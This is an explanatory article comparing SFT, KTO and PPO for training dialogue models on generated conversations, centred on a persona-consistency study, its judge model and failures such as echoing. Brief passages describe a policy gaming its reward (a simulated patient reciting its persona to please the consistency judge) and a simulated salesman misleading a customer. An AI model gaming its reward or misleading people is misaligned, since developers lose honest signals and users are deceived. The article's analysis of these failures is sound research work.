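# Fine-tuning dialogue models on generated conversations: SFT, KTO and PPO compared

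## What it means to train a dialogue model on generated conversations

A dialogue model is a language model that takes a conversation so far and generates the next message. Chatbots are the familiar example, but a dialogue model can also play the person on the other side, such as a patient in therapy or a customer whose internet has failed. Developers adapt these models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on text chosen for the purpose. Much of that text now comes from language models. Two models exchange messages, and a program records the conversation as training data.

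Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to produce the lines in the recorded conversations. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses lines that are each labelled desirable or undesirable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write new lines during training and adjusts it based on their scores. Few studies try all three on the same task. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does so for models that play assigned characters.

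### Replies as probabilities

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write in this form:

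π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_θ(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is a reply of T tokens, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, if a reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. The symbol π comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a dialogue model, the situation is the text so far and the policy is the model being trained.

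Fine-tuning changes the parameters θ, and therefore the probabilities the model assigns to replies. Every prompt uses the same parameters, so an update made for one conversation also shifts the replies in others. Developers rely on this, since training on one character should help with the next, but a bad pattern learned from one transcript can also appear in other conversations.

### From transcript to training examples

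*DialogueForge* (2025) describes a simple way to produce a transcript. One model plays the human and another plays the chatbot. They take turns generating a message from the full history until the conversation reaches a set length or the simulated human ends it. Abdulhai and colleagues call the two sides the user simulator, which plays the patient or student, and the task agent, which plays the therapist or teacher. The simulator's prompt includes a persona, which describes the character it has to play.

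To train the simulator on the result, a developer cuts the transcript before each of the simulator's lines. The input is the scenario, the persona and everything said up to that point, and the target is the next line. A ten-line conversation with five lines by the simulator gives five examples, and the last has nine earlier lines in its input. If one of those nine is a mistake, it stays in the history that the target has to fit.

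Training text for chat models must also mark who is speaking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the usual format, in which special markers divide the text into a system message with instructions, user messages and assistant messages. A developer can train a model to play a patient by putting the patient's persona in the system message and the patient's lines in the assistant messages. Training then counts prediction errors only on the patient's lines, a practice called masking. The model still receives the other speaker's lines as context but is not trained to produce them.

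One conversation can provide two training instances. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), Veyret, Brabant and colleagues at the telecommunications company Orange make one instance for the customer and one for the assistant, each with the other role's turns masked. The trained model can then play both roles in a conversation while a program swaps the role prompt at every turn. A relatively small number of transcripts can also produce a large training set. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), 119 recorded runs of a team of agents produced 2,435 stretches of training text, with about 17 million tokens that counted towards the loss.

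### Why developers generate conversations

Simulated users are older than large language models. Veyret and colleagues cite work from 1997 onwards that used them to train and test dialogue systems. They are still used for much the same reason. What a person says next depends on what the system has just said, so a fixed transcript, which can't respond, is a poor test.

Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot that DeepMind presented in 2022, brought training on generated conversations to large models. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on replies that human raters had preferred and on well-rated dialogues that broke none of their rules. They then applied reinforcement learning, using an older relative of PPO. Sparrow played both the user and the agent, and its statements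 received scores based on human ratings. Those that scored well enough were stored as context for later turns, up to a length of 12 statements. Besides this self-play, the training used questions from a dataset, conversations with people and hostile questions from another prompted model.

The most obvious attraction of generated data is its low cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a preference judgement costs about a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. Writing conversations with a model is also cheap, and developers can reduce the cost further. In *APIDA-Chat* (2025), an expensive model writes a small set of dialogues about searching for programming tools, and a three-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on them then generates new ones at a fraction of the computing cost. Abdulhai and colleagues needed two or three days on two GPUs to generate and score 1,200 conversations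 for one scenario, some of them 60 lines long.

Privacy matters most when conversations are sensitive. Orange could train on 87,677 customer conversations with identities disguised, but few developers have such an archive, and therapy transcripts are even harder to get. Abdulhai and colleagues used invented patients instead of real user data to reduce potential harm.

The last reason is that training or testing a therapy chatbot requires simulated patients who stay in character, and general-purpose models play such patients badly. Abdulhai and colleagues describe simulated depressed patients who recover after a few turns, and they cite earlier work in which a simulated student was easily talked into a learning style that suited the teacher. They attribute these failures partly to the training that makes assistants helpful and cheerful. This is why researchers are interested in fine-tuning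 the simulator itself.

Generated conversations are not necessarily faithful copies of real ones. In a blind comparison, 16 volunteers at Orange found conversations by gpt-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, the least realistic. Those by a far smaller model fine-tuned on real customer messages seemed almost as realistic as real conversations.

### Whose conversations?

The phrase "its own conversations" can mean text generated by the current model, an earlier version of it, or a mix of several models.

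PPO trains on text from the current model. The policy writes a line, gets a score, is updated slightly and writes again. A developer who saves a batch of conversations and trains on it for a while ends up using text from an earlier version of the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* deals with this by working in cycles, with the updated model running the next round of tasks. In the persona study, Abdulhai and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on a mixture of about 39,000 lines from conversations by three model families, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Many of the lines it learned to imitate therefore did not come from any version of that model.

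Researchers call text on-policy if it comes from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else. Zhao and colleagues count text from an earlier version as off-policy, but Lambert calls the first training samples for DeepSeek's R1 model on-policy although they came from an earlier checkpoint, R1-Zero. Text from the current model can also be slightly off-policy. Glaese and colleagues note that this happened with Sparrow's training data because their sampling method drops unlikely tokens, so the text did not quite follow the model's own probabilities. The words "offline" and "online" instead describe whether training uses a fixed dataset or collects new text along the way.

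The source of the text determines which situations the model is trained on. Off-policy text can contain good replies that the model would rarely produce on its own, while on-policy text contains the mistakes it actually makes and the awkward conversations that follow from them.

The choice between fresh and previously generated text is separate from the choice of method, although the two are often linked. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used ordinary SFT to train a model on its own answers to reasoning questions, keeping only correct, short answers and generating new ones from the current model throughout. The answers quickly became shorter without losing accuracy. When the filter stayed the same but a new dataset was generated only after every 50 steps' worth of questions, the answers shortened modestly and accuracy fell substantially. The size of the effect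 may differ for conversations, which, unlike reasoning questions, mostly lack checkable answers. Still, the result makes the persona study harder to interpret, because SFT and KTO used the mixed pool while PPO used fresh lines. If PPO does better there, the fresh text may be part of the reason.

### Rewards, judges and reference models

A reward is a number that rates a piece of text, with higher numbers for better text. Sparrow's rewards came mainly from models trained to predict human ratings. Abdulhai and colleagues instead use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, instructed to judge whether a line contradicts the speaker's persona. The share of lines that don't is the speaker's prompt-to-line consistency. Both kinds of reward only approximate what the developer wants, so a policy can learn to produce replies that score well without meeting the developer's goal. For example, a simulated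 patient could satisfy a consistency judge by reciting the persona in every line.

The reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, is a partial safeguard. Developers use it to measure how far the policy's probabilities have moved. In reinforcement learning, they usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with this distance. Glaese and colleagues used such a penalty to stop Sparrow from collapsing into a single high-scoring reply. KTO also measures its changes against a reference model, but plain SFT doesn't use one.

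### One line, three methods

One of the personas that models play in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues is Ethan Thompson, a 27-year-old who grew up in Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, and works on sustainability at a brewery in Eau Claire. In a printed conversation, Alexandra, played by another model, asks what brings him to this part of the world. Ethan answers that he comes from the Pacific Northwest, spent his summers hiking in the Cascade Range and works for a search-and-rescue non-profit. The judge rejects this answer because it contradicts his persona, and also rejects his next line, about rescuing a hiker from a cliff. Three of his five lines pass, for a score of 0.6.

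Given the Wisconsin persona and Alexandra's question, SFT raises the probability of each token in the false Pacific Northwest answer, regardless of the judge's verdict. One such line in thousands will do little harm, but if many lines ignore their personas, the model is repeatedly trained to ignore them too. A developer can avoid this with filtered SFT, which drops the lines that fail a score threshold before training starts.

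KTO keeps the line in the training data and uses its score as a label. Abdulhai and colleagues round each line's score to 0 or 1, so this one counts as undesirable and training lowers its probability relative to the reference model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues designed the method in *KTO* (2024) to learn from yes-or-no labels on single outputs. That suits recorded conversations, which normally contain only one reply at each point and so offer no pair to compare. But the label does not include what Ethan should have said. If the model becomes more likely to say Chippewa Falls, that has to come from other lines labelled desirable or from what the model could already do.

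PPO gives the current policy the persona and the conversation so far, and trains on the new reply the policy generates instead of the recorded line. Suppose Ethan mentions Chippewa Falls in one reply and a childhood in Oregon in another. The judge scores both, and the update makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely, in a step of limited size. If the updated policy stops placing Ethan in Oregon but starts calling him a nurse, the new error also gets a low score, even though no recorded conversation contained it.

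KTO and PPO share a weakness because both depend on the judge, which evaluates each line without the rest of the conversation. The judge passes Ethan's third line, about five years with the invented non-profit, because on its own it sounds like an environmentalist with a strong sense of community. KTO would treat that line as a good example, and PPO would reward similar lines.

The methods also started from different models. Abdulhai and colleagues ran SFT first and then applied either KTO or PPO to the result, so KTO and PPO both began with a model already trained on lines like Ethan's. For each scenario, SFT took about half an hour, KTO about five hours and PPO about ten, with the judge occupying two GPUs throughout the PPO run.

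| Method | Examples | Labels | Scorer during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Recorded lines worth imitating | None, though filtered SFT needs scores beforehand | No |
| KTO | Recorded lines, both good and bad | Desirable or undesirable, one per line | No |
| PPO | Personas and scenarios; the policy writes the lines | None | Yes, for each new batch of lines |

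## Generating the conversations and scoring them

In the persona study by Abdulhai and colleagues, SFT, KTO and PPO all depended on the same set of recorded conversations, and KTO and PPO also depended on scores from the same judge. Faults in the conversations could therefore affect all three models, and faults in the scores could affect the KTO and PPO models. The study's printed transcripts show several such faults.

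### Two models and a stock of personas

Abdulhai and colleagues set up three scenarios, which were online chats between strangers getting to know each other, lessons, and therapy sessions. They took 100 invented life stories from earlier work for the chats. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini expanded 27 learning styles into short first-person descriptions for the lessons. For example, a "narrative" learner in elementary school asks for anecdotes that turn abstract ideas into stories. The same model generated descriptions of 100 patients with problems such as anxiety, grief or imposter syndrome for the therapy sessions.

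The two models then take turns writing lines. Both get reminders to stay in their roles and keep their statements under two sentences. If a model departs from its role, the program running the conversation regenerates the line. The patient model is also instructed not to recite the persona, and the therapist model is instructed to ask about anything that contradicts an earlier statement. The therapist's prompt also forbids opening a reply with a phrase such as "Here's what the therapist might say", presumably because earlier attempts had opened that way.

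Three small models wrote the conversations: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Each conversation had 10, 20, 40 or 60 lines. The study's main text gives about 800 conversations per scenario, but its appendix gives 1,200. The larger number fits the reported total of 39,000 lines if the conversations were spread evenly over the four lengths. If so, the total includes both speakers' lines, and the patient or student spoke only about half of them. The 60-line conversations, where a speaker has the most time to drift, would contain 46% of all lines.

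### Filtering and planning

Abdulhai and colleagues kept both good and bad conversations, but Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues (2024) discarded most of theirs in *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk*. They wanted an agent that follows a script, such as a doctor or shopkeeper who asks a client a set series of questions. A 30-billion-parameter model played the client and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family played the agent, for up to eight exchanges.

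The smaller model had trouble following a written script, so Ulmer and colleagues turned each script into a graph. The nodes are questions for the agent, and the arrows leading out of a node are answers the client might give. After the client speaks, a language model picks the listed answer closest to what the client said, or none of them. If it picks one, the program gives the agent the next question; otherwise, the agent improvises.

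This produced about 9,000 dialogues. Ulmer and colleagues scored each by how far it had got through its graph, fine-tuned the agent on different subsets, and tested every resulting model in 100 new dialogues. The original agent reached an ending in 26% of them. Training on the whole set raised this to 29%, while training on a random tenth lowered it to 24%. Training on the best 5%, about 450 dialogues, raised it to 36%, but the best 1% raised it to only 29%, probably because too little data remained.

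With 100 test dialogues per model, some of these gaps may be due to chance. But nine people also rated a sample, and they preferred the model trained on the best 5% of dialogues on five of six questions. They usually found that training on all the dialogues made the agent worse. Keeping every dialogue with at least five completed steps improved the automatic scores, but the raters judged the resulting agent no better than the baselines on task success and overall quality. Even the better agents sometimes ignored the script after the first question or went back to the start and got stuck in a loop.

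*ConsistentChat* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) generates the user's and assistant's messages separately instead of simulating a live exchange. It defines nine kinds of conversation, such as solving a problem or asking for health advice, each with a typical course. For a given scenario, the open model Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct first writes all of the user's questions, then uses the full list to write all of the assistant's replies in a single pass. The second reply can therefore take the sixth question into account, which isn't possible when a model writes turn by turn. The resulting dataset has about 15,000 conversations with about 15 messages each.

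In a preliminary test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of about 10,000 real ChatGPT conversations, and the set with the most consistent conversations produced the most consistent model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 6.93 on two consistency benchmarks when trained on the planned conversations, compared with 6.67 when trained on the best of four rival datasets. One of the two judges was the Qwen model that had written the questions, so it may have favoured its own style.

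If the questions are planned in advance, the user can't react to the replies. When the second reply is confusing, the third question won't ask for an explanation because it is already written. This matters less for training an assistant on orderly conversations than for training a simulated patient, who has to respond to whatever the therapist says. A live exchange includes those reactions, but it also lets mistakes build up.

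### Three measures of consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues score a speaker in three ways, each an average of yes-or-no verdicts. Let P be the prompt containing the persona, and let r₁, …, r_T be the speaker's lines. J(x, y) is 1 if the judge finds y compatible with x, and 0 otherwise.

Prompt-to-line consistency compares each line with the persona:

C_prompt = (1/T) × Σ J(P, r_t), summed over t = 1, …, T

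Line-to-line consistency compares each line with the same speaker's earlier lines:

C_line = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(r_i, r_t), summed over t = 2, …, T, with the minimum over all i < t

Because of the minimum, a line fails if it conflicts with even one earlier line. In practice, the judge receives the conversation so far, without the persona, and lists the earlier lines that conflict with the new one, rather than comparing every pair.

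Q&A consistency tests the speaker's beliefs with K multiple-choice questions. The judge writes five of them from the persona, along with the correct answers a_k. After each line, the model playing the speaker answers them, and â_{t,k} is its answer to question k after line t:

C_Q&A = (1/(T × K)) × Σ Σ J(a_k, â_{t,k}), summed over all lines t and questions k

The prompt for answering includes the persona as well as the conversation, so a model can find the right answer in the persona even if its own lines contradicted it, which makes the test easier than it sounds.

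An invented patient shows how the scores can diverge. Nora is a retired nurse who lives alone and is afraid of flying. After each of her five lines in a conversation, she answers two questions: whom she lives with and whether she still works.

| What Nora tells the therapist | Fits the persona | Conflicts with an earlier line | Correct answers out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She retired from nursing two years ago | Yes | – | 2 |
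| 2. Her son has moved in with her | No | No | 1 |
| 3. She cooks more now that there are two of them | No | No | 1 |
| 4. She has always loved flying | No | No | 1 |
| 5. She has a night shift at the hospital tomorrow | No | Yes, with line 1 | 0 |

One of the five lines fits the persona, so prompt-to-line consistency is 0.2. Three of the four lines after the first don't conflict with any earlier line, so line-to-line consistency is 0.75. Five of the ten answers are correct, so Q&A consistency is 0.5.

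If Nora's first line had been about yesterday's shift at the hospital, all five lines would contradict the persona, and prompt-to-line consistency would fall to 0. But her fifth line would no longer contradict her first, so line-to-line consistency would rise to 1.

Abdulhai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in conversations of up to 300 lines. As Llama's and Mistral's conversations got longer, prompt-to-line scores gradually fell while line-to-line scores rose. The researchers suggest that the wrong lines generally agree with each other. But under their formula, a single early line with the right fact should make every later line that contradicts it fail. Their explanation still works if the speaker never stated the fact, or if the judge overlooks it in a long history. For example, Ethan, the brewery worker from Wisconsin who claimed to come from the Pacific Northwest, never mentions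 Wisconsin, and nothing he says conflicts with his invented career in search and rescue.

The averages for the three source models contain more cases like his:

| Role | Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Student | Gemma | 0.511 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| Student | Mistral | 0.728 | 0.975 | 0.892 |
| Patient | Llama | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
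| Patient | Gemma | 0.665 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| Patient | Mistral | 0.863 | 0.964 | 0.810 |
| Chat partner | Llama | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
| Chat partner | Gemma | 0.871 | 0.900 | 0.780 |
| Chat partner | Mistral | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.793 |

The chat partners Llama simulated hardly ever contradicted themselves, but well over a third of their lines contradicted their personas. If the three models contributed equally, roughly 31% of the students' lines, 27% of the patients' and just under 20% of the chat partners' failed the prompt-to-line test. SFT trained the model to imitate these lines along with the rest.

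Larger models did not solve the problem in the patient role. In samples of 30 conversations, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.946 as a student and 0.974 as a chat partner but 0.639 as a patient. That model was also the judge, so it rejected more than a third of the lines it had written as a patient. Qwen3-32B scored 0.459 as a patient.

### How well the judge agrees with people

All of these scores depend on the judge. To test it, Abdulhai and colleagues had people rate lines on a scale from 1, completely inconsistent, to 6, completely consistent. They counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent and compared the result with the judge's verdicts. The average agreement in their table is 80.03%, with large differences between the entries:

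| Scenario | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.55% | 94.32% | 49.60% |
| Lesson | 90.00% | 89.77% | 71.86% |
| Therapy | 88.18% | 89.77% | 78.18% |

For Q&A consistency in the chats, the judge and the raters agreed about as often as two coins would.

Percentages like these can make a judge look better than it is, because some agreement happens by chance. If two raters each call 90% of lines consistent at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It is (A − E)/(1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the example, 90% observed agreement would give a kappa of only 0.44. In the table, the average kappa between the judge and people is 0.552. Among the people, average agreement was 72.91% and average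 kappa was 0.303, so they often disagreed about what counts as consistent.

The study's text, unlike its table, gives average agreement of 76.73% and an average kappa of 0.400 for the judge, and 69.16% and 0.063 among human raters. The project page by Abdulhai and colleagues repeats these figures. The text's separate figures for lessons and therapy match the table, so the overall averages may be left over from an earlier version. The difference matters most for the human raters, because a kappa of 0.063 would mean that they barely agreed beyond chance and would be a poor standard for testing any judge.

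Abdulhai and colleagues chose prompt-to-line consistency as the training signal, partly because they found that it matched human intuition most reliably. But in their table, averaged over the three scenarios, the judge agreed with people on 91% of line-to-line verdicts and only 84% of prompt-to-line verdicts, and kappa was also higher for line-to-line. The choice still makes sense because prompt-to-line consistency takes less compute, and a drifting speaker cannot improve it by repeating the same false story.

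The test was also small, with 75 questions, or about 25 per scenario. The raters saw the conversation so far, which the prompt-to-line judge does not see.

### Verdicts that don't match their reasons

Agreement rates also give little information about the kinds of mistakes a judge makes. The judge in the persona study explains each verdict in a sentence, which is included in the printed transcripts. In one lesson, the student has an "integrative" learning style and likes to connect history, art and science. The teacher introduces Zeus in Homer's epics, and the student links him to Greek tragedy, ideas of justice, public opinion and the order of the universe. The student scores 0.4 despite fitting the persona very well.

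The judge was told to answer YES if a line contradicts the persona and NO if it fits. Its explanations say that all five lines fit, but it answers YES to the first, third and fourth and NO to the last. It gives no separate verdict on the second, only the explanation that the line doesn't contradict the persona. Three lines therefore count as contradictions and two as consistent. The judge seems to have used YES to mean "yes, this fits". In KTO, these three good examples would carry the label "undesirable", and PPO would give similar replies no reward.

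The opposite mistake occurs in a lesson about Napoleon. The student is supposed to learn by working through practical cases, such as designing a sustainable system, but instead restates what the teacher has just said about Napoleon's charisma and ambition. One of the student's lines opens with "Sure, here's a brief response". The score is a perfect 1.0, although three of the five explanations call the line a contradiction. Some explanations also confuse the student's background with Napoleon's.

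In the printed therapy transcripts, YES has the opposite meaning and marks a consistent line. The scores printed there match the verdicts, so the program apparently handled the switch correctly. Otherwise, a patient with a score of 0.8 would have received 0.2.

A judge's explanation can be wrong too, so trusting it over the verdict is not a reliable fix. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers altered the labels attached to texts before a model judged them. The judges often rationalised the altered label in their explanations. The experiment covered only summaries and had no confidence intervals, but it shows that a fluent explanation need not reveal how a judge reached its verdict.

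The judge may be wrong to reject one line in the therapy transcripts. Alex, an IT technician with imposter syndrome, tells the therapist that one wrong move could bring everything crashing down. The judge rejects the line because Alex is supposed to credit luck for his success, not to fear catastrophe. But fear of exposure is a familiar part of imposter syndrome, and the judge accepts a later line in which Alex is afraid of being "found out".

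The order of verdict and explanation may matter. In the therapy transcripts the verdict comes first, so the explanation can't have influenced it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), models checking whether programs met their requirements also gave the verdict first, and they rejected more correct programs when asked to add an explanation and a correction afterwards. The judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave their explanation before the verdict, and were less reliable without it. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but putting the explanation first seems safer.

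### Copied lines and lost roles

Even a judge that made no mistakes would miss some bad conversations. In one example, Deborah, a community liaison in Fayetteville, West Virginia, chats with Emilia, an artist who lives near Duluth, Minnesota. Deborah says that as a community liaison she finds solace in nature. Three lines later, Emilia says that she is also a community liaison and finds solace in the Duluth area's parks and trails. Deborah repeats Emilia's sentence word for word, and the two exchange nearly identical lines until the conversation ends.

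Deborah scores 0.4 because the judge detects that she doesn't live near Duluth. It doesn't penalize the copying. If Emilia had come from West Virginia, the same conversation could have scored 1.0. A line-to-line check wouldn't catch the copying either, because a repeated sentence is consistent with itself.

Anaís, a social work student from Chicago who likes to cook, does score 1.0. All of her lines are compatible with her persona, but together they make a poor conversation. She is talking to a chef, also called Ethan. She mentions bridging cultural gaps in three of her five lines and twice thanks him for his interest in her story. By the end she is sharing her "culinary creations", a phrase from his introduction. Both speakers had instructions to take turns asking questions, but neither asks any.

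Consistency can also conflict with quality. Abdulhai and colleagues found Llama's conversations much more varied than Mistral's, and suggest that this is why Llama scored lower on consistency. Selecting only consistent lines from their pool would therefore favour Mistral's less varied conversations. They also acknowledge that the measure may give low scores to a speaker who changes for a good reason, as patients in therapy sometimes do. The measure doesn't cover honesty either. A simulated salesman can stay in character while misleading a customer, a harm that researchers measure separately as belief misalignment.

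Deborah's copying is an example of a wider problem. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) use the term "echoing" for cases where a model drops its assigned identity and takes on its partner's. At Salesforce they ran more than 2,500 conversations, most between a customer and a seller of hotel rooms, cars or supplies. In one, the customer's agent started talking like the hotel, and the hotel's agent carried on and accepted the customer's package. Echoing rates in the sales conversations ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model. The customer was more likely to echo than the seller, perhaps because developers train models mainly to serve customers, not to act as them. Models that play patients or students are in a similar position.

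Echoing began around the eighth turn on average, which suggests that the 40- and 60-line conversations in the persona study were more prone to it than the short ones. It was rarer in medical consultations, where the roles of doctor and patient may be easier to keep apart. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Abdulhai and colleagues fine-tuned, was an exception, echoing in 30% of the consultations compared with 11.5% of the sales conversations. Most of the conversations with echoing still ended in a completed deal, so a developer who checked only for task success would have kept them.

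Researchers have several explanations for why models lose their assigned roles. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that instructions at the start lose influence as a conversation grows, and adds that models trained to please may follow what their partner seems to expect. The models' own habits also matter. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), models held 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, it drifted towards a style of its own, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's style, though not equally. Claude Haiku had a strong influence on its partners' style, while GPT-4.1 nano's style changed easily. A pool written by three models may therefore contain three distinct styles, most pronounced in the longest conversations.

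Stronger instructions help only a little. Shekkizhar and colleagues told the customer that it was not responsible for the hotel's success, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two thirds of conversations. Requiring each reply to begin by stating the speaker's role worked better, lowering the rate to about 9% for the GPT and Claude Sonnet models they tested.

Changing how the program presents the history may work even better. In many setups, both models receive the same transcript with fixed labels such as "client" and "responder". *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) instead stores who said what and relabels the transcript for each speaker, so that a model's own lines appear as "self" and the other's as "partner". People found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary format, depending on the pair of models, and in none with relabelling. The judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the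 relabelled conversations, but these were apparently false alarms.

The result of zero calls for some caution because Luo and Laban describe human checks of every relabelled conversation, but the caption of their results table mentions only conversations that the judge had flagged. If the caption is right, the human checkers would not have seen echoes that the judge missed. Relabelling is still very easy to try. The chat prompt in the persona study contains the whole conversation as text, much like the ordinary format, and the model continues after its character's name.

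### Checks before training

The printed transcripts suggest three inexpensive checks, for the answer key, duplicates and role swaps.

A developer can check the answer key by writing a few dozen lines whose correct verdicts are obvious, half of them compatible with a persona and half not, and running them through the whole scoring program. This reveals reversed labels and missing verdicts that a developer may not notice by reading the prompt. Replacing YES and NO with words such as CONSISTENT and CONTRADICTS makes a mix-up less likely. Once the real data has been scored, a second model can check whether each explanation matches its verdict. Jin and Chen include a similar comparison in their tests of code reviewers. A human then needs to read the mismatches, since either the explanation or the verdict may be wrong.

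A program can detect duplicates without a language model by calculating what share of each line's five-word sequences already appeared in earlier lines by either speaker. Deborah's third line would score 100%. Anaís's repetition would be harder to catch because she mostly repeats ideas in new words, but the program would find the sentence in which she thanks Ethan again. Greetings and short answers repeat naturally, so the threshold for flagging a line should depend on its length.

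The simplest sign of a role swap is a speaker's label in the middle of a line. In a printed lesson about neurons, the student asks a last question and then writes the teacher's answer too, including the label "Teacher". The judge passes the line, and it remained even though Abdulhai and colleagues regenerated lines when a model left its role. If it stays in the training data, SFT will train the student to answer its own questions.

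Scoring each line against both personas reveals subtler swaps. Deborah's sentence about Duluth fits Emilia and not Deborah, which suggests that the model playing Deborah has taken on Emilia's identity. Much of what Anaís says would suit the chef equally well, so it is weak evidence that the model is playing Anaís.

A developer can test the judge by presenting the therapist's lines to it as if the patient had spoken them. If the judge accepts most of them, it is probably responding to the topic of the conversation and not to the persona. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *Instruct Once, Chat Consistently in Multiple Rounds* to train a small model to recognise lines that fit a character. They used the other speaker's lines from the same conversation as examples of lines that don't fit.

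How to handle a flagged line depends on what is wrong with it. A good line that was wrongly scored should be rescored rather than dropped. Copied lines and lines with swapped roles should stay out of the SFT data, but KTO can still use them if the developer labels them undesirable.

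## Supervised fine-tuning: imitating the generated lines

SFT measures how badly the model predicts each recorded line and adjusts the parameters to predict it better. The measure is called the loss. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write it in this form:

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(y*_t | x, y*_<t), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here x is the input, y* is the recorded line of T tokens, and y*_<t stands for the tokens before position t. For a reply whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the loss with natural logarithms is 0.693 + 0.916 + 0.105, or about 1.71. The second token contributes most because it has the lowest probability. If training raises that probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 1.31.

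The model derives each token's probability from a score. A training step raises the recorded token's score and lowers all the others. Suppose the line for Ethan, the brewery worker from Wisconsin, begins "I grew up in", and the model gives Wisconsin a probability of 0.5, Oregon 0.3 and Minnesota 0.2. If the recorded line continues with Oregon, the scores change by +0.7 for Oregon, −0.5 for Wisconsin and −0.2 for Minnesota, all multiplied by the same step size. Wisconsin, the correct answer, is lowered the most because the model gave it the highest probability.

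Supervised fine-tuning also makes good alternatives less likely. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the loss treats every token except the recorded one as equally wrong. Training on a line that contains "Chippewa Falls" therefore makes the model less likely to say "Wisconsin" in its place, although both are true.

### Every line counts as a good example

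*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang et al., 2026) fits several training methods into one formula, in which each example has a weight. In reinforcement learning, the weight depends on how well the example scored and can be negative. In SFT, the weight is always 1, so the loss treats every line in the dataset as equally worth imitating, including the bad ones.

If the three source models contributed equally to the persona study's chats, 18.5% of the imitated lines contradict the persona. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so a perfect imitator would contradict its persona just as often.

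If Llama imitated the generated lines perfectly, it would become more consistent as a chat partner and as a patient, but less consistent as a student. After fine-tuning, it was more consistent than its training data as a chat partner and as a student, but less consistent as a patient. A model can be more consistent than its data if the wrong lines are wrong in different ways, because favouring likely tokens will then tend to lead it to the right answer.

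### Filtered SFT and expert iteration

Filtered SFT makes the assumption more reasonable by removing low-scoring lines before training. The judge accepts 81.5% of the chat lines. But keeping only those lines raises the share from Mistral, whose lines are less varied, from a third to 39%, and lowers Llama's share to 25%.

A threshold for whole conversations can discard far more than one for single lines. Suppose each line passes with probability 0.815, independently of the others. A speaker with five lines, as in a 10-line conversation, would make no mistakes 36% of the time. For a speaker with 30 lines, the figure is 0.2%. Real mistakes cluster, so more long conversations would pass than this estimate suggests, but a strict filter would still remove most of the examples of staying in character for an hour of therapy. Filtering single lines avoids that loss, but the rejected lines remain in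 the histories of later examples.

A bad example can still pass a filter. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, trained models to fix software bugs and kept only the runs in which the final code passed every test. Some of these runs still contained long loops in which the model repeatedly read the same files. Because the steps were nearly identical, they had a large combined effect on training, and fine-tuning a model on its own successful runs could make it considerably worse. The researchers then removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. Deborah's copied sentences in the persona study are a similar problem, since a consistency filter can let them through.

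Expert iteration repeats the filtering with new conversations each round. The current model generates them, a scorer picks the best, SFT trains the model on those, and the updated model generates the next batch. Over many rounds this can make the model's output less varied, but the training examples stay close to its current behaviour.

Filtering fresh text in this way is already a weak form of reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) shows that giving accepted replies a weight of 1 and rejected replies a weight of 0 in the usual reinforcement learning formula is the same as sampling replies from the model and applying SFT to the accepted ones.

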